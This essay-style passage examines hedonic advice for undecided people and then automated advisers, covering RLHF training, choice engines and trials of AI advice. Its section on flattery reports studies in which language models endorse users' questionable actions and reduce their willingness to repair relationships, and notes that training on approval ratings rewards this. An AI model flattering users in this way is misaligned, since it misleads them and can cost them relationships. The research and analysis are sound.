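Dolan, Kavetsos and Tsuchiya (2013), in *Sick but satisfied*, found that people's trade-offs between health and length of life can change when they are told how satisfied they would be. They asked 645 people in Britain to choose between five years in poor health and three years in full health, and sometimes added how satisfied they would be with life in poor health. When poor health meant extreme pain, the promise of high life satisfaction made people about 32 percentage points less likely to choose the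 shorter, healthy life. When it meant being unable to walk, the reduction was 14 points. So some preferences that look like settled values may be based on forecasts of how satisfying a life would be. But people who read that a life would be highly satisfying may have assumed that it also included friends, work and independence, so the result doesn't show that they cared only about mood.

Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that people should learn as much as possible about how each outcome would feel and then decide by whatever criteria they like. Kahneman once defended experienced utility alone, but by the time of his lecture he had also moved to a hybrid view, and he saw no obvious basis for setting the trade-offs. An adviser can't tell from either position what to say to someone who has the information and still can't decide. But both imply that a better mood is one consideration among several,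 so a large difference in mood between the options can justify a recommendation when little else is at stake.

### Reporting, recommending and setting a default

Advisers can report how other people found an option, recommend it, or make it the default, meaning what happens if the person does nothing.

Reporting other people's feelings requires the least justification. Even an adviser who believes that welfare consists in satisfied preferences can do it, because the reports may help someone form a preference. But the way the adviser presents them can also influence the choice. According to Loewenstein and Ubel, patients who hear a treatment's risks before its benefits choose differently from those who hear the benefits first, and vivid stories from other patients can make people ignore more informative statistics. Ubel's team has found that showing the risks in graphs can remove both effects.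 Maya's adviser should therefore set out both jobs on one page and give figures before anecdotes. The adviser should also disclose how many engineers supplied the ratings, how much they differed, and whether any had left.

To recommend an option, an adviser must also believe that feeling better is good for the person, and should say so. The student's adviser might tell her, "Take the quiet room. People rarely get used to traffic, and I'm assuming you care more about sleep than about the view." She can then correct the assumption. The adviser should also say how likely the recommendation is to be wrong and mention anything important that the comparison leaves out.

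A default needs the strongest justification because it affects people who aren't paying attention. *The Economist as Therapist* (Loewenstein and Haisley, 2008) gives an example that doesn't depend on happiness. Many American employers match their staff's pension contributions up to a limit, but some staff contribute too little to get the full match. Since nearly everyone prefers more money to less, Loewenstein and Haisley favour enrolling staff at the level that earns the full match and letting them opt out.

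The freedom to opt out protects people who know what they want, but someone without a preference has little reason to use it, so a default comes close to deciding for her. If Maya's adviser offered to accept job A on Friday unless she objected, she might well end up in that job because of a 56% probability. A university could more reasonably assign quiet rooms by default, if it explained why and let students swap. Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, says that nudgers, who steer people without removing options, accept that those who reject a nudge may have good reasons. If many students swapped, the university should ask whether it had misjudged what they wanted.

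### The paternalism objection

An adviser acts paternalistically when they steer people for their own good because those people may not reliably pursue it themselves. Loewenstein and Haisley defend what they call light paternalism, which leaves people free to choose otherwise, but critics have several worries about it.

John Stuart Mill thought that ordinary people know far more about their own good than any outsider can. Sunstein replies that a person making a choice must know how she will feel, which is harder than knowing how she feels now. The best prediction for Maya combined her own forecast with her adviser's, giving hers about a third of the weight, so neither should ignore the other.

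The philosopher Jeremy Waldron worries about people's self-respect when others manipulate their choices, even if the manipulation serves their real interests. This is a good objection to hidden defaults and slanted reports, but a weak one to an open recommendation that Maya asked for. The economist Edward Glaeser argues that officials are no more rational than the people they steer, and care less about those people's welfare than about their own. Loewenstein and Haisley answer that officials at least don't face the same temptations and may have more time to work through complicated decisions. But Glaeser's point about motives also applies to private advisers, so a recruiter on commission from the capital firm shouldn't choose which engineers Maya talks to.

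Sugden and others value people's freedom to make their own mistakes and learn from them. Loewenstein and Haisley reply that people can't learn much from saving too little if they discover the mistake just before they retire. Maya could leave a bad job and choose better next time, so Sugden's objection is stronger in her case.

Anyone who steers people also needs a standard for what is better for them, and the choices people actually make can't provide it. Loewenstein and Haisley reject reported happiness as the only standard because people adapt to bad circumstances. They also doubt standards that count only informed or undistorted choices, because somebody has to decide which information to give and which choices to discard. They suspect that in practice this person would rely on judgements about what makes people happy.

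They would therefore steer people only in fairly clear cases. One option may be better whatever the person's tastes, as with the employer's pension money. An outcome may be plainly bad, such as bankruptcy after expensive short-term loans. Or people may have a goal of their own, such as quitting smoking, and keep failing to act on it. Maya's choice fits none of these, so by this test nobody should nudge her towards either job.

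When someone asks for advice and has no preference, there is nothing for a recommendation to override. The remaining danger is that she will adopt her adviser's values because she is unsure of her own. If she doesn't know how much enjoyment matters to her, an adviser who recommends an option because it is enjoyable is supplying a goal as well as a way to reach it, and should tell her that.

### Maya: information and a trial

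The shorter commute isn't enough to justify recommending job A to Maya. The jobs also differ in pay and project size, and the uncertainty in her ratings is far larger than job A's lead. Kahneman estimates that abolishing commuting would reduce the share of time American women spend in an unpleasant state from 18% to about 16.5%. He thinks this would be a major achievement for a society, but for one person it is a small gain compared with everything else in a job.

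The adviser should tell Maya that the jobs are nearly level and help her arrange a month's trial of job B while both offers are still open. They should agree in advance on what would count as a clear result. Suppose a month of ratings would predict her long-run enjoyment of the work with a standard error of 0.5. The existing prediction is 3.0 with a standard error of 1, so the trial would get four-fifths of the weight when the adviser combined the two predictions.

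If Maya rated the work at 4 on average, the new prediction would be 3.8. Job B would lead by 5.2 points a day, with a probability of about 93% that it was better, if the rest of her table was right. If she rated the work at 2, job A would lead by 7.6 points, with a probability of about 98% that it was better. If she rated it at about 3.2, the jobs would be level, and the adviser should say that enjoyment doesn't settle the question. Averaged over all the results she might get, acting on the trial would gain her about 2.3 points a day compared with taking job A, and perfect knowledge would gain her 2.6.

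A standard error of 0.5 may be too low, since everything is new in the first few weeks. The last week's ratings should probably count for more than the first week's. Even with a clear result, she would still have to decide whether to put her own enjoyment ahead of the £300 a month for her father.

### A patient who may live with a disability

A sixty-year-old man with bowel cancer might have to choose between two operations. One would leave him with a permanent colostomy. The other would spare his bowel but make the cancer more likely to return. He wants to live, dreads the bag, and can't say which matters more to him.

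His dread of a colostomy is probably a poor forecast of how he would feel with one, because colostomy patients' moods are close to other people's. Kahneman argues that healthy people who put a value on an illness are mostly expressing fear of it. He calls paraplegia a part-time condition, because a paraplegic person who is laughing at a joke need not feel any different from anyone else.

Health economists rate illnesses on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for full health, then multiply the rating by the years spent in that state to get quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A colostomy patient who would give up 18 of 120 months to live the rest in full health rates the condition at 102/120, or 0.85. Patients tend to rate their own condition higher than people who only imagine it do. *The role of adaptation to disability and disease in health state valuation* (Menzel, Dolan and colleagues) suggests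 that much of the difference may come from adaptation.

Patients might also be different kinds of people from the general public, or read the scale differently. *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values* cites a meta-analysis in which patients and the public gave almost identical values to hypothetical illnesses, but patients gave higher values when they rated their own illnesses. That suggests living with an illness accounts for much of the gap. However, *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* describes one meta-analysis that found no significant difference between patients' and the public's preferences, and a larger, more recent one that found a significant difference.

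Dolan and Kahneman (2008), in *Interpretations of utility and their implications for the valuation of health*, argue that preferences are unlikely to provide meaningful data about experiences like these, and that economists should try to measure the experiences more directly. But even people with first-hand experience disagree. In a study that Kahneman describes, people whose colostomies had been reversed remembered life with a colostomy as hell, and in the time trade-off they put the loss at twice what current patients did. Some adaptation may itself be a loss, as Sen argued about people who learn to enjoy small mercies. *Whom should we ask?*, a review of this debate, quotes a similar objection about a happy slave. A man who has found new pursuits since his operation has adapted in a better way than one who has stopped wanting to leave the house.

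The adviser should therefore correct the patient's forecast but not recommend the colostomy on the basis of other patients' moods. The patient should hear that people with colostomies mostly feel about as well as anyone else, and that the typical patient would give up 18 months out of ten years to be rid of one. Dolan wants happiness data to guide how health services spend public money, but says that preferences have much more legitimacy in private decisions. If the patient remains undecided and the colostomy greatly improves his chance of survival, the extra years are a better reason to recommend it than any evidence about mood.

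The advice would differ for other disabilities, since people don't adapt equally to all of them. Using British data, Dolan compared the same people's life satisfaction in 1999 and 2004. The worst level of mental health was associated with a fall in life satisfaction at least three times as large as the fall associated with the worst level of pain. He calls the findings on pain inconsistent, so an adviser can be more confident in warning about a treatment that often leads to depression than about one that leaves some pain.

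### Whether to have a child

Suppose a woman who can't decide whether to have a child asks what research on happiness implies. The findings sound discouraging. Loewenstein and Ubel report that marital satisfaction typically falls while toddlers are in the house, and that people in one study were happier shopping for groceries than spending time with their children. Dolan concludes from the research that children have no effect on life satisfaction, though people vary considerably.

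She can't infer from any of this how she would feel over a whole life with or without a child. The grocery comparison shows only how parents felt during two activities, and a parent who is bored at bath time might still have been lonelier without the child. Loewenstein and Ubel add that children may lower a person's average happiness but widen the range of her feelings, and so make her feel more alive. Like Flaubert's Emma Bovary, she might want something to happen to her even if it brings anguish.

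Her choice about whether to have a child meets almost none of the conditions for hedonic advice. It affects whom she will love, how free she will be and whether another person will exist. Parenthood may also change the standards by which she judges her happiness, as Baumann warns, and she can't try it for a month. The adviser should report the evidence without making a recommendation.

The evidence can still help her. If she hopes that a baby will rescue her marriage, the finding about toddlers is a good reason to think again. A description of parenting may not convey what it demands, so one programme that Loewenstein and Haisley describe gives teenagers at risk of pregnancy a doll that needs constant attention. Looking after a friend's baby for a weekend might teach her something similar, though it wouldn't show her how she would feel about her own. If she does have a child, the adviser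 can be more definite about smaller choices, such as how to share the night feeds, because the options differ mainly in how they feel and plenty of parents have tried them.

### Signs of misuse

Over several years, an adviser might tell Maya to take the shorter journey, turn down the larger project, skip the evening class and stay at home. Each recommendation could be right, but people enjoy hard climbs and absorbing work, so a hedonic adviser should sometimes recommend the demanding option. An adviser who never does is probably measuring fatigue better than absorption, or overlooking pleasures that take years to arrive. To check, the adviser needs enjoyment ratings from clients who took the harder option against advice. If they consistently enjoy it more than predicted, the predictions are biased towards comfort.

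Comfort can also displace things that people value for other reasons. Loewenstein and Ubel point out that a wine connoisseur may enjoy an ordinary glass less than a novice does and get more pleasure only from very fine bottles. Learning about wine may have reduced her pleasure overall, but they suspect most connoisseurs wouldn't want to become novices again.

Advice can also create the preference that seems to confirm it. If Maya takes job A on her adviser's recommendation and says a year later that she prefers it, she may be right. But she might have said the same about job B, so her approval is poor evidence that the advice was good. The risk is greatest with undecided people, who have no earlier preference to compare with the new one. Before advising Maya, the adviser could ask her to write down what a good year would contain, and later compare that with her ratings of ordinary days. An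 adviser with many clients could also compare equally undecided people who received opposite recommendations. If both groups end up equally keen on the option recommended to them, their enthusiasm is evidence of the adviser's influence and only weak evidence of which option was better.

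## Hedonic objectives in automated advisers and their measured effects

A company whose automated adviser has millions of users could compare opposite recommendations far more easily than Maya's adviser could. It could recommend jobs like A to half of a large group of undecided engineers and jobs like B to the other half, then ask them all a year later how their days felt. But companies mostly train these systems on signals that arrive within minutes. Those signals don't measure how happy a user becomes or what the user would prefer if informed.

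### Clicks, viewing time and approval

A recommender system is software that picks which videos, articles or products to show each person. It typically predicts what a user will click on or how long they will watch, shows them the items with the highest predictions, and adjusts later predictions to fit what they do. Suppose Maya watches videos about other people's careers from ten at night until one in the morning and goes to bed miserable. The system counts all three hours as a success. Viewing time doesn't measure how she felt while watching or how tired she was the next day, so it can rise while total utility falls. It doesn't reveal an informed preference either, since she might not have started watching if she had known how she would feel at one.

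Viewing time comes closest to decision utility, the weight things have in people's choices, but the system may also influence those choices. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which recommender systems shaped people's preferences over time instead of adapting to them. This is a particular worry for someone like Maya, who has no settled preference for a system to adapt to.

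Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn partly from people's approval of single replies. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, describe the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare possible replies and say which they prefer, and training then makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. In a common version, each reply gets a score r, which developers fit to the raters' answers with the formula

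P(a rater prefers reply 1 to reply 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a reply that scores 2 points higher than the other has about an 88% chance. The developers then adjust the model to produce replies with high scores.

These scores are also a kind of decision utility, applied to paragraphs rather than jobs. Suppose an adviser could either tell Maya that she is clearly thoughtful and should trust her instincts, or ask her to spend a week on the train and rate every journey. A rater might reasonably enjoy the first reply more. Neither the rater nor Maya knows which reply would lead to better days, so their approval is at best a forecast of total utility. It also falls short of an informed preference, because the most important information doesn't exist until she starts the job.

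### Flattery

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with users or flatters them more than the facts warrant. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 language models on requests for advice and on descriptions of questionable behaviour. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On average, they sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 online forum posts where readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong.

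Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot that was either flattering or not. The flattering one endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do. Those who talked to it rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In another experiment, the effect was no weaker when people believed the reply came from an AI instead of a human.

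People still trusted the flattering replies more and were more willing to use the model again. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that people rated the flattering replies 9% higher in quality. Developers who train models on such ratings will therefore tend to reward flattery.

A hedonist can't conclude from this that flattery makes people unhappy, because the experiments mainly measured judgements, intentions and opinions of the chatbot. Being told that you were right can feel good, and some quarrels are not worth repairing. But if the chatbot talks someone out of an apology that would have saved a friendship, she could lose years of company after a pleasant ten-minute chat. Nobody followed these participants for long enough to find out whether they suffered such losses.

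*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) comes a little closer to measuring happiness. People who had used a flattering chatbot reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions, though they spent as much time with others as before. The chatbot seemed to lower their satisfaction by making them feel almost as understood as the people in their lives did. This result was exploratory, and satisfaction with one's social life is a judgement, not a record of feelings. In the same research, 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, when about a third would be expected to by chance. People may therefore not choose the chatbot that leaves them more satisfied.

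### Why delayed outcomes are hard to train on

The obvious remedy is to train on later outcomes, but it is hard to tell which advice, if any, contributed to them. If Maya exchanges fifty messages with an automated adviser and later reports a good year in job A, some of the messages may have helped, or she may have been happy for an unrelated reason, such as falling in love. Anderson and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem, in which feedback becomes rarer and noisier as the delay grows, and training drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful. Companies also charge by usage and set targets for keeping customers, so they have little reason to pay for follow-ups.

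Anderson and colleagues illustrate the harm with a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals and each time gets the comforting answer that the other person is probably just busy. No single answer is wrong, but weeks of them can delay an honest look at the relationship. A rater who sees one reply at a time would never penalise these answers.

Researchers have described three ways to supply a longer-term signal. The easiest is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's view. Researchers would still have to check that these features lead to better outcomes. The hardest is to compare whole conversations by how they eventually turned out, which means collecting results over weeks or months.

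As an intermediate option, a developer can train a second model to predict the eventual outcome from a partly finished conversation, and reward each reply by how much it changes the prediction. Suppose the model first predicts that Maya's working days will average 2.6. After one reply it predicts 2.8, after another 2.7, and a year later her measured average is 3.0. The rewards are +0.2, −0.1 and +0.3, which add up to 0.4, the measured outcome minus the first prediction. The intermediate predictions affect only how this total is divided among the replies. Since the first prediction is the same whatever the adviser says, the conversation with the highest total reward is still the one with the best outcome.

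This method works only if someone eventually measures the outcome. For users who never answer a follow-up, training has to use the last prediction instead, and may then favour replies that raise the prediction without making anyone happier. The method also does not determine which outcome to measure. A hedonist would measure how Maya feels over the year, while a preference theorist might measure whether she stands by her decision.

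### A mode for long-term well-being

Anderson and colleagues propose that companies train and test at least one mode for long-term well-being and make it widely available for users to switch on. The user would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does what she asks, a collaborator that thinks with her, or a coach that challenges her. When the coach disagreed, it would briefly explain why, citing her own goals or the evidence, and she could always overrule it. Companies would state each mode's aim and repeat their tests after every major update.

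Anderson and colleagues reject momentary pleasure as the aim. A woman in labour may be in great pain and extremely happy, and an athlete may be proud of a session that hurt. Conversely, someone may enjoy scrolling through social media with a bag of snacks while knowing it isn't good for him. People get used to short-term gains, and a system that amplifies addictive pleasures may leave its users with less pleasure later. They also cite a tradition from Aristotle to Martha Nussbaum that identifies living well with flourishing or fulfilling one's potential.

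Most of these reasons count against maximising instant utility but not against maximising total utility. A hedonist who adds up happiness over a whole life already includes the athlete's later pride, the smoker's later illness and the fading of any pleasure. Only the appeal to flourishing challenges the hedonic account itself, and Anderson and colleagues don't commit to that or any other doctrine. An adviser aiming at total utility could therefore accept nearly all of their design.

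The two aims would still lead to different measurements. Anderson and colleagues want to track regret, clarity, progress towards goals and life satisfaction. Progress is hard to define for someone who hasn't decided what she wants. Regret is risky to target for the same reason, because an adviser could lower Maya's regret by persuading her that whichever job she took was the right one. This would also be flattery, but the adviser would be rewarded for it later. Her ratings of ordinary working days would be harder, though not impossible, to manipulate.

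Anderson and colleagues would keep training on immediate preferences as the default and ask only for an additional mode. This is their reply to critics who might defend that default because an assistant concerned with people's long-term good could seem intrusive or moralising. The reply is fair, but it limits how many people the proposal would help. Most people in the experiment with three chatbots picked the flattering one. Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, also surveyed 148 students, many of whom would rather discuss a personal problem with a friend-like persona or an ordinary commercial chatbot than with one that acted as a coach.

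Anderson and colleagues address the objection that follow-ups would be noisy and invade people's privacy. They answer that users could opt in and be asked as few questions as possible, and that companies already train on measures such as engagement, whose long-run effects nobody audits. That justifies trying follow-ups, but volunteers may differ from other users. If they are more contented, for example, an adviser trained on their answers could be wrong about everyone else.

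Other critics might prefer to change the product around the model instead of its training, for example by adding reminders or a choice of roles. Such changes are quicker to make, but Anderson and colleagues think they would keep conflicting with a model that has learned to please. The evidence on flattery gives their view some support. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, whether a reply's style was warm or machine-like did not significantly change how flattery affected people's judgements.

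Paternalism is the most important objection when a person's preferences are unclear. Anderson and colleagues respond that she is free to choose the mode and to overrule it, but they admit that labels and defaults can still steer her. Maya can probably choose a mode better than she can choose between the jobs. She may be sure that she wants a frank adviser that gives weight to how her days will feel, in which case the company would be following a preference she has.

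Kumar and colleagues tested an easier change, asking raters a different question. Teachers, counsellors, fitness coaches and others with experience of giving advice compared replies to 50 requests for help with self-discipline, without being told who or what had written them. They ranked replies from the language models GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the most popular human answers, and the gap widened when they judged likely long-term benefit instead of overall effectiveness. GPT-4o did better than the newer GPT-5 on most measures, though it was slightly more sycophantic. A developer could easily ask raters about long-term benefit, but their answers would still be guesses about strangers. The study did not check whether the people who asked for help became more disciplined or happier.

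### Choice engines

In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2024) proposes "choice engines" to help people avoid mistakes when they choose. An engine asks a person about her situation and preferences, then recommends one or more options. People give too much weight to immediate costs, so a car buyer may balk at paying $800 more for a fuel-efficient model that would save her $8,000 over ten years. An engine could point this out and list the cars as good, better and best for her, while leaving her free to buy any of them. For pensions, he suggests enrolling employees in whichever plan is most likely to improve their well-being, which may not be the plan they would have picked.

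Such an engine could be more or less paternalistic. It might only offer a menu, require several extra clicks before someone can choose a plan with high fees, or forbid the plan. Sunstein insists on a high degree of free choice because people care about different things. He also warns that engines may have biases of their own and that companies may design them to exploit customers.

The car example works because nearly everyone would rather have the $8,000. Maya isn't making a comparable mistake. An engine could correct her if she had forgotten the return journey, but after that it would need her preferences, which she doesn't have. Gabriel and colleagues' suggestion that an assistant show users several plans has the same limitation. Anderson and colleagues' mode could do more for her, since follow-ups with other engineers would provide information that she can't, but it would have all the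 problems of predicting one person's feelings from other people's.

Sunstein points out that information can itself be unpleasant, which hedonic advisers could easily overlook. In one large sample he describes, the average person would pay about $1 to avoid seeing graphic warning labels on sugary drinks. Some people would also pay not to receive reports on their energy use. A hedonic total has to include these feelings. One discouraging conversation about a job that will last for years hardly matters, but an app that sent its user a critical message at every meal might make her less happy overall.

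*Liberal AI* (Sunstein, 2026) argues that choice engines can respect the liberal commitment to freedom of choice. *Brave New Nudge*, an essay published by the Cosmos Institute, replies that the greatest danger of choice engines is that they work. Mill's argument that people are the best judges of their own good weakens if a machine knows a person's biases and future wants better than she does. For Maya, the machine's advantage is still small, since the best available forecast rated the two jobs nearly equal. If forecasts became much better, the case for letting her decide would have to depend more on the value of deciding for oneself.

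### A trial of personal advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has run the largest of these trials of whether AI advice improves people's lives. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues recruited 2,302 people broadly representative of British adults. Each participant chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024.

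Eight groups discussed the topic they had chosen. The instructions to the model varied in whether they stressed safety, asked for concrete actions, and included the participant's personal details. The ninth group, a control, talked about hobbies or interests. All participants answered questions about their mood and health before the conversation, immediately after it, and two to three weeks later. About 95% took part in the follow-up.

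By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, who had received suggestions about hobbies from the chatbot. People followed career advice somewhat less often than health advice (64.8% against 73.0%). They followed advice about as often when more was at stake, and 62% of those who called their problem very severe said they had followed it. These figures are self-reported, and some participants may have wanted to please the researchers.

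People who discussed a problem showed no benefit in well-being over the control group, who chatted about their hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, they scored 0.09 lower than the control group on a combined measure (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03). Because the control group had just enjoyed their chat, this doesn't necessarily mean that the advice left anyone worse off than before. At the follow-up, the difference was −0.02 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04). If one unit is about one standard deviation, as is usual for such scores, any average benefit over the hobby chat was probably smaller than a twentieth of a standard deviation.

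People who followed the advice improved more than those who ignored it. The same was true of suggestions about hobbies, where the difference was, if anything, larger. Perhaps people who were ready to make changes were both more likely to act on suggestions and more likely to feel better anyway. A company that surveyed only the users who took its advice could easily mistake their improvement for an effect of the advice.

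The combined measure is a problem for a hedonist because it doesn't weight answers by how much each contributes to pleasant experience. Luettgau and colleagues extracted it from what the answers to ten questionnaires had in common. The questionnaires covered depression, anxiety, physical symptoms, sleep, social life, feelings about work, general well-being and current mood. If Maya moved to a job that she enjoyed more but slept worse, the better mood and the worse sleep could cancel out in the score. A hedonist would count her lost sleep only for its effect on how she felt.

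Some of the questions are also poorly suited to measuring the effect of a single conversation. The short depression and anxiety questionnaires usually ask about the past two weeks, which a 20-minute chat can't change. An immediate fall in those scores would mean that people saw the two weeks differently after discussing their problems.

More importantly, the trial didn't test hedonic advice. Nobody instructed GPT-4o to predict which option would feel better to live through, or trained it on how earlier users had felt. Participants brought a personal problem, which didn't have to be a choice between options, and many may have known what they wanted. The trial also lacked a group that used no chatbot. The result is good evidence that ordinary AI advice is no better for people's well-being than a pleasant conversation with the same model, and it should make companies cautious about claiming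 otherwise. But we can infer little from it about what would happen if an adviser predicted how undecided people would feel and based its recommendations on that.

### Trials that measured mood or attitudes

In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Flourish, a phone app aimed at raising well-being. Its chatbot asks users how they feel and suggests activities, such as writing in a journal, going for a walk or paying someone a compliment. The researchers randomly assigned 486 American students to either the app or a waiting list. Every two weeks for six weeks, all the students answered questions about their positive and negative feelings.

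By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive feelings than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation, but their negative feelings did not differ. If both sets of answers are accurate, students with the app had a better balance of pleasant over unpleasant feeling, which is what a hedonist wants. The gain came from feeling calmer and from avoiding a decline in contentment that the other students reported. How energetic they felt did not change significantly. A developer who rewarded an adviser for results like these should check that it didn't start to favour restful options over absorbing ones.

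However, the evidence is weaker than it looks. Students on a waiting list know they are missing something, and students with a new app may expect to feel better and answer accordingly. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises it and owns shares in it. The app also suggested small activities, such as giving a compliment, that are mostly pleasant and undemanding, and these are much easier to recommend than a job.

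Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationship matters, such as setting boundaries or repairing a strained relationship, for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five consecutive days. The chatbot remembered earlier conversations with one group, had a summary of a long questionnaire for another, and had no personal information about the rest. In all three groups, people came to find the chatbot more useful and competent, felt closer to it, and became more willing to act on its suggestions. Giving the chatbot personal information made no difference to how much people regretted what they had shared or decided.

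None of these results measures whether anyone felt better from day to day. They may even mislead, because an adviser can seem more useful each day without improving its user's life. After five days, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking friends or experts. Comfort with human advisers had also fallen in two of the three groups, but not in the group whose chatbot used the questionnaire. An undecided person who is less comfortable asking people for advice could hear less often from those who have lived through her options.

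| Trial | What the researchers compared | Feelings measured | Approval or attitudes measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | Advice on a problem and a chat about hobbies | Mood, but combined with symptoms, sleep and social life | Whether people followed the advice and thought it made them feel better |
| Cachia and colleagues | A well-being app and a waiting list | Positive and negative feelings, every two weeks | Comments on using the app |
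| Akbulut and colleagues | Chatbots with and without personal information | None among the reported results | Closeness, usefulness, regret and willingness to take advice |
| Cheng and colleagues | Flattering and unflattering replies | None among the main outcomes | Quality, trust and wish to return, besides feeling in the right |

### What a direct test would require

A direct test would need people who face a real choice and have no clear preference. Researchers could check whether people lack a clear preference by asking them about the same options in different words and by slightly improving one option, as Maya's adviser did. The automated adviser would then predict which option would feel better to each person, and the researchers would record the predictions before anyone chose.

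Researchers would randomly assign some people to hear the recommendation and others to hear only a neutral description of the options, in conversations of the same length and warmth. A third group could get help forming an informed preference. Everyone would later rate ordinary moments over many months, whether or not they had followed the advice. The researchers should ask separately about satisfaction with life and with the adviser, because Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that people's opinion of an adviser is a poor guide to its effect on them.

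The test would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about

n = 16 / d²

people in each. The engineers' ratings of their work varied with a standard deviation of 1.2, or 9.6 points over an eight-hour day. Job A's lead of 1.2 points is an eighth of that, so even if everyone in one group took job A and everyone in the other took job B, each group would need about 1,000 people. A recommendation would have a much weaker effect. If it raised the share who took job A from 50% to 75%, the average difference between the groups would be only 0.3 points, and each group would need about 16,000.

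If one option felt better by one standard deviation, a study of the same recommendation would need only about 250 people in each group to detect an effect. Researchers should therefore begin with choices like the student's two rooms, where the gap in feeling may be large and a term is long enough to measure it. They couldn't fairly recommend the noisy room to anyone, but they could compare students who are told "take the quiet one" with students who are told only that one room overlooks a busy road.
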